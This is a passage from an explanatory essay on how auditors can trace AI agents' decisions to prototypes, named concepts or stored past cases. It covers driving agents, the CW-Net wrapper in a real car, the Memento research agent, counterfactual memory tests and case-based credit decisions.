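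Confidence did not rise along with accuracy. Vamshi and Yang write that the prototypes may not increase "overall reported confidence", apparently meaning confidence in the car. This is not a disadvantage here, because people who trusted the car more would have been wrong more often in the scenes where it failed.

The result is more encouraging than the results for bird photographs, where lay participants believed more than half of a ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. But the test was easier in one respect, because every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar scene was unsafe. Participants could do well by noticing that a red obstacle appeared in none of the prototypes, without understanding how the agent uses them. Four ordinary screenshots from the standard game might have helped as much as the prototypes did. A control group shown such screenshots would settle this, as would including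 unfamiliar scenes in which the car drives safely.

Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. Automatic and hand-picked prototypes did about equally well for acceleration, and people slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

### What a single match explains

The score sheet explains only one action, taking the encoder's representation of the state as given, and even that explanation can be uninformative. In the example above, the car's acceleration is 0.69 because the state's similarity to the acceleration prototype is 0.69 and the weight is 1, so a reader could work out the similarity from the acceleration alone. With one prototype per action, the explanation is little more than that the car accelerates because the situation resembles one in which it accelerated.

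Several prototypes per action can be more informative. Borzillo and colleagues show a model with six prototypes, three for each action. Its braking prototypes show the car approaching a bend, which gives a reason to brake. But one prototype counts towards both steering left and accelerating, so its meaning depends on the action. Vamshi and Yang found that as the number of prototypes increased, reward in BipedalWalker rose and then levelled off, while reward in Pong eventually fell.

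The sheet also does not show what the agent is trying to achieve. A car steering left to follow the road and one steering left to cut across the grass could both match the left-turn prototype. To tell them apart, an auditor has to watch the next few seconds, because the wrapper compares only the current state and contains no plan. A Pong state consists of four consecutive frames, which can show where the ball is heading but not what the agent will do next.

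The auditor also cannot see why the encoder placed the state near that prototype. It could have responded to the bend, or to something else on the screen that usually appears with bends. The projections add to this uncertainty. They are trained to produce the right action, so they may bring any state that calls for steering left close to the left-turn prototype, even if a person would see no resemblance.

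### Named concepts in a real car

Kenny and Shah later worked with the company Motional to apply the wrapper to a real self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), they replaced the prototypes with named types of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

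The car's planner proposes several paths and scores each on how closely it resembles human driving. The new wrapper, CW-Net, converts the planner's internal vector for each path into probabilities for the named concepts, then computes the score from those probabilities alone. In simulation, CW-Net's driving results were within 1% of the original planner's.

In one test, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. This faithful explanation led the team to remove the cone, and the car still braked in the same place, which ruled out the driver's theory. But Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it recognises a concept. They suggest combining concepts with prototypes, which would at least show which past scenes the current one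 resembles.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The caution was justified, because the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. Explaining the planner's output therefore did not explain the car's behaviour, and the useful clue was the low probability of a concept that should have been active. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, notes that this was an early experimental planner with known gaps.

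In the 2024 tests on recorded scenes, CW-Net found 77% of the concepts that were present, but only 23% of the concepts it reported were correct. If the planner drives as well as before using such unreliable labels, the concept probabilities probably contain information about the scene that the concepts' names do not describe.

To test the explanations on more people, Kenny and colleagues showed 120 participants online versions of three situations from the road tests. Participants who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46, respectively). The researchers chose these situations because the explanations had been useful in them, so the study does not show how often the explanations are useful. MIT News reports that in larger studies with real situations from Las Vegas, the explanations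 significantly improved people's predictions of what a self-driving car would do.

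## Memento: a language model agent with a bank of past cases

Memento, a language model agent from August 2025, can add a case every time it finishes a task, whereas the prototypes in a driving agent stay fixed after training. It answers research questions that take many steps, such as searching the web, reading files and running code. Image classifiers with prototypes perform only about half of the four-step cycle of case-based reasoning. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed Memento to perform the whole cycle without changing the language model itself.

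### From past plans to a new plan

Memento has two language models. The planner breaks a task into subtasks, and the executor carries them out with tools such as a search engine. The planner then reads the results and either writes a new plan or gives the final answer.

Only the planner uses the case bank. Each case consists of a situation s (the task), an action a (the plan) and a reward r, which is 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. Zhou and colleagues write the agent's policy as

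π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where M is the case bank and the sum covers every case c in it. The retrieval rule μ gives the probability of choosing each case, and p is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading the situation and the case. Suppose the bank holds two cases, which the rule retrieves with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the language model would begin with a web search 90% of the time after reading one and 40% after reading the other, the agent begins with a web search 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time.

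In terms of the cycle, μ retrieves a case, and p reuses and revises it to fit the new task. The software then retains the new situation, action and reward as another case. Aamodt and Plaza's revision step comes after a solution fails a test, whereas the language model does much of its revising while it writes the plan, before trying anything.

The simpler of two retrieval rules picks the past cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one. The other uses a small network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the planner will succeed at task s after reading case c. Its training loss is −log Q after a success and −log(1 − Q) after a failure, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the plan works and 1.61 if it doesn't. In practice, the agent reads several of the highest-ranked cases at once, although the formula draws only one. The agent performed best with four cases.

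### What the case bank added in 2025

Zhou and colleagues ran the agent with and without its case bank. Another language model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

| Test | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher (seven sets of research questions) | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 17.4% | 24.4% |

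The planner was GPT-4.1, so these gains may not carry over to current models. The gains also depend on the comparison. In a separate test, the agent worked through the DeepResearcher questions five times. With the trained retrieval rule, it led the version without cases by at most 1.9 points, and the final scores were 85.4% with cases and 84.5% without. The version without cases improved by 5.8 points over the five rounds, so most of the rise in the learning curve did not come from the case bank.

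Memento's best-known result is 87.9% on the public questions of GAIA, a test of long tasks that involve tools. This result is even weaker evidence of how much the cases help, because it counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the same pair of models scored 70.9%.

On DeepResearcher, Memento scored 72.2% with no cases in the prompt, 77.9% with one and 78.5% with four. Because one case gave nearly all of the gain seen with four, the planner may mainly need an example of a good plan, and many different cases might work equally well. Cases from four of the question sets also raised scores on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the agent learning transferable strategies. Giving the planner unrelated cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

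### Successors in 2026

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested Memento's design on tic-tac-toe with GPT-5 nano as the player. The opponent played perfectly, so a draw was the best possible result. A direct copy of the design drew no games. Most games ended because the agent made an invalid move or the software could not parse its answer.

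After the researchers fixed the message format, removed duplicate cases and balanced good examples with bad ones, the agent drew 81.8% of its games. But it still counted every move in a lost game as bad, including the sound ones. The researchers' own agent, REAPER, reviews each finished game and rates every move on whether it was sound at the time and whether it helped, so a sound move from a lost game can serve as an example to follow. REAPER also condenses its reviews into about 20 general rules. It drew 86.8% of its games.

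With the reviews alone, the agent drew 82.6% of its games, so most of the improvement came from the rules, which are harder to audit because a rule does not refer to any one case. The reviews may also contain errors, because GPT-5 nano, which wrote them, chose an optimal move only 84.3% of the time when playing on its own at the same reasoning setting. Rada and Lisý tested the memory only on tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that the agent soon meets the same ones again.

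Other successors move further from individual cases. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns past cases into written knowledge, warnings and skills that other agents can read. This method matched or beat the best alternative on all six types of task tested. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to set the rewards in training and reports gains of up to 5.85 points. The model absorbs the cases into its parameters during training, so an auditor has no retrieved case to examine when the model is in use.

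### What the log proves

Memento can log which cases it retrieved for each plan. The log reliably records which cases were in the planner's prompt, but the language model may have ignored them. In the web search example, suppose the model would begin with a search 90% of the time whichever case it read. The formula then gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90%. The formula still holds and the log still lists a case, although the case made no difference.

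In Memento, similarity only determines whether the planner reads a case. The similarity score is not used after that, and the case is one passage of text among many, with no term of its own in the output. A prototype wrapper for a driving agent does not have this gap, because each similarity is a term in the sum that produces the action.

The trained retrieval rule doesn't show whether a case contributed to the agent's success either. Q rises whenever the agent succeeds after retrieving a case, even if the task was so easy that the agent would have succeeded without it. A high Q therefore shows only that a case tends to accompany success.

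Similarity between the old solution and the new one is also weak evidence of whether the agent used the old one. In *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, Stocker (2026) gave a case bank to an agent that writes programs for data science competitions. Over 108 retrievals, the retrieved cases were close in meaning to the new problem (average similarity 0.88), but the new code had much less in common with the old (0.31). Stocker considers this consistent with the agent borrowing ideas instead of copying code, but it is equally consistent with the agent borrowing nothing. Stocker leaves the experiments that could settle the question to later work.

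### Remove, replace or alter the case

Those experiments change the case and check whether the action changes. An auditor would return the agent to the moment before the decision and run it many times, since language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If the agent searches the web in 19 of 20 runs with the case and in 18 of 20 without it, the case hardly matters. If it searches in only 4 of 20 without the case, the decision depended on it.

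Removing one case at a time can mislead an auditor when the prompt contains four. If two of them support the same plan, removing either one may change nothing, so the auditor also has to remove both together. Replacing a case with an unrelated one tests whether its content matters or whether any example would do. Altering a detail, such as the database the old plan used, tests whether the new plan changes to match.

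*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on four agents with memory, though not on Memento. It distinguishes raw experience (step-by-step records of past tasks) from condensed experience (lessons drawn from those records). The table gives some of the results for one agent on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

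| Language model | Change to the memory | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Reference records replaced with unrelated ones | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Agent's own records emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Condensed lessons replaced with meaningless symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Steps in the agent's own records shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |

Raw records clearly affect these agents' behavior. When the lessons were replaced with symbols, the agent completed only one fewer task out of 134, so it was barely using their content. This pattern held for several other models and agents. The large drops in performance need careful interpretation, because an unrelated or scrambled record can confuse an agent that would have done well with none. Emptying the agent's own records, which comes closer to removing them, lowered performance by 6.8 points.

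The effect also depends on the task. On two question sets that are also part of DeepResearcher, replacing another agent's raw records with unrelated ones changed its score from 62 to 63 on one set and from 48 to 47 on the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the language model already knew enough to answer. This doesn't refute the gains Memento reported on both sets, because Memento used a different language model and had web access. But it makes it more important to test Memento with unrelated cases, which the paper didn't do.

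All these figures are success rates over whole tests, so they can't show whether a case caused one disputed action. An agent could take different steps and still succeed equally often. *DriftGuard* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It restores the agent to a saved state, neutralises one suspect memory and compares the next action with the original, repeating this three times for each memory and taking the majority result. The tools and surroundings also have to be in the same state as before, so running this test later requires saving much more than a list of retrieved cases.

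Researchers have built variants of this comparison for other purposes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes an optional check that attributes an unsafe answer to memory only if the agent answers safely with its memory empty. *ConMem* (2026) runs the comparison before storing a memory, to predict whether the memory will help or do harm. *MemHarness* (2026) keeps the memory but changes one fact about the situation so that the memory no longer applies. If the agent still follows the memory, it is relying on the case without good reason.

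### Credit decisions that follow from past cases

Another option is to take the final decision away from the language model. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, do this for credit card applications. They build on an earlier formal method that describes each past application by its factors, such as a limited credit history, and its outcome. The method treats cases as arguments that can defeat each other:

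1. A default outcome, say approval, stands unless a past case defeats it.
2. The new application rules out every past case with a factor that the applicant lacks.
3. A remaining case attacks the default if their outcomes differ. It attacks another case if their outcomes differ and it has all of that case's factors and at least one more. If another case with the same outcome lies in between, only the less specific of the two attacks.
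4. A case stands if nothing attacks it, or if cases that stand defeat all its attackers.

Suppose the bank rejected applicant A, who had a limited credit history, and approved applicant B, who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but long, stable employment. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. Case B does not apply because the new applicant does not share all its factors. Case A applies and defeats the default of approval, so the answer is rejection. If the new applicant also had insufficient income and long, stable employment, case B would apply, defeat case A and restore the approval.

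An auditor can test whether a decision depends on a particular case by removing that case and recalculating. Without case A, the original applicant would get the card. But a traceable decision can still be a poor one. If the new applicant had long, stable employment and a sufficient income, case B would drop out again and the method would reject the applicant for lacking a disadvantage, because it does not consider which factors count in an applicant's favour.

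The language model is still needed for two tasks because the past cases are stored as ordinary text. For each past case, it judges whether the new applicant's factors cover everything in the case's description, which decides whether the case is relevant. It then identifies which of the applicant's factors the past case contains. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on 50 invented sets of ten past cases, measuring accuracy as agreement with the outcome the formal method gives when all the factors are correct.

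| Factors in the new application | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, default rejection | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, default approval | GPT-4o, default rejection | GPT-4o, default approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 7 | 42% | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| 8 | 70% | 62% | 74% | 66% |
| 9 | 88% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 98% | 96% |

With six factors, the system did worse than a coin toss. Giving a language model all the cases in one prompt worked better, scoring 42% to 76%, but it did worse than the system with nine or ten factors. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows.

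A simpler explanation is the design of the test. There were only ten possible factors, so an application with all ten covers every past case, and "relevant" is always the right answer. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant, and the language models tended to label too many as relevant. Picking out the factors was also easiest with ten, because the researchers had already used the same prompt to discard descriptions that a language model misread. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the formal part works when the judgements before it are easy. An auditor of this system should spend most of her time on the relevance judgements.

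### How stored experience goes wrong

An agent with a case bank can add its own mistakes to the bank. A prototype network can learn a spurious feature from its training data, but it does not add its own mistakes to its prototypes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents the same initial cases and varied what they stored afterwards. The agents answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network.

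| New cases stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents performed worse when they stored every new case than when they stored none. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce a similar output, including any error, and could then store that error as another case. Checking cases against the correct answer worked best, but outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key, so a person would have to check them. Using a language model to check them instead was much less reliable, and the driving agent performed worse with the cases it approved than with no new cases.

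Memento keeps failed plans, labelled as failures, so that the planner can avoid them. According to Rada and Lisý, a language model judge assigns these labels, and a failed plan that it wrongly labels a success becomes an example to follow.

Deleting a bad case may not be enough if the agent has already drawn lessons from it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty lesson and then draws the same lesson again from the results. They recommend storing only the raw records and outcomes and writing new guidance for each task. In their tests, this approach had the highest overall success rate and used the fewest calls to the language model on average. It should also help auditors, who could trace the guidance for a task back to records that still exist.

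Cases can also go out of date. A plan that worked on a website last year may fail after a redesign, even though the task description and the similarity score are unchanged. Xiong and colleagues delete cases that the agent rarely retrieves and cases that have led to poor results. The agent has to fail a few times before such a rule can identify a case as outdated.

Lessons can mislead in the same way. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent had to list the Anker chargers in an online shop. It typed the search but did not submit it, saw no chargers, and followed a stored lesson about missing results. When run without the lesson, it pressed Enter and found the chargers.

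A case bank can become too large for anyone to read. Stocker points out that Memento keeps every case without a quality filter, and Zhou and colleagues mention the old problem of "swamping", in which the effort of searching a growing bank outweighs the benefit of its cases. The Memento experiments on DeepResearcher used about 3,000 tasks. At one minute per case, an auditor would need 50 hours to read a bank of that size, and the agent would be adding cases while the auditor read. An auditor investigating one plan can start with the four cases the planner read, but can't tell from them whether the bank contained a better precedent that the retrieval rule missed.
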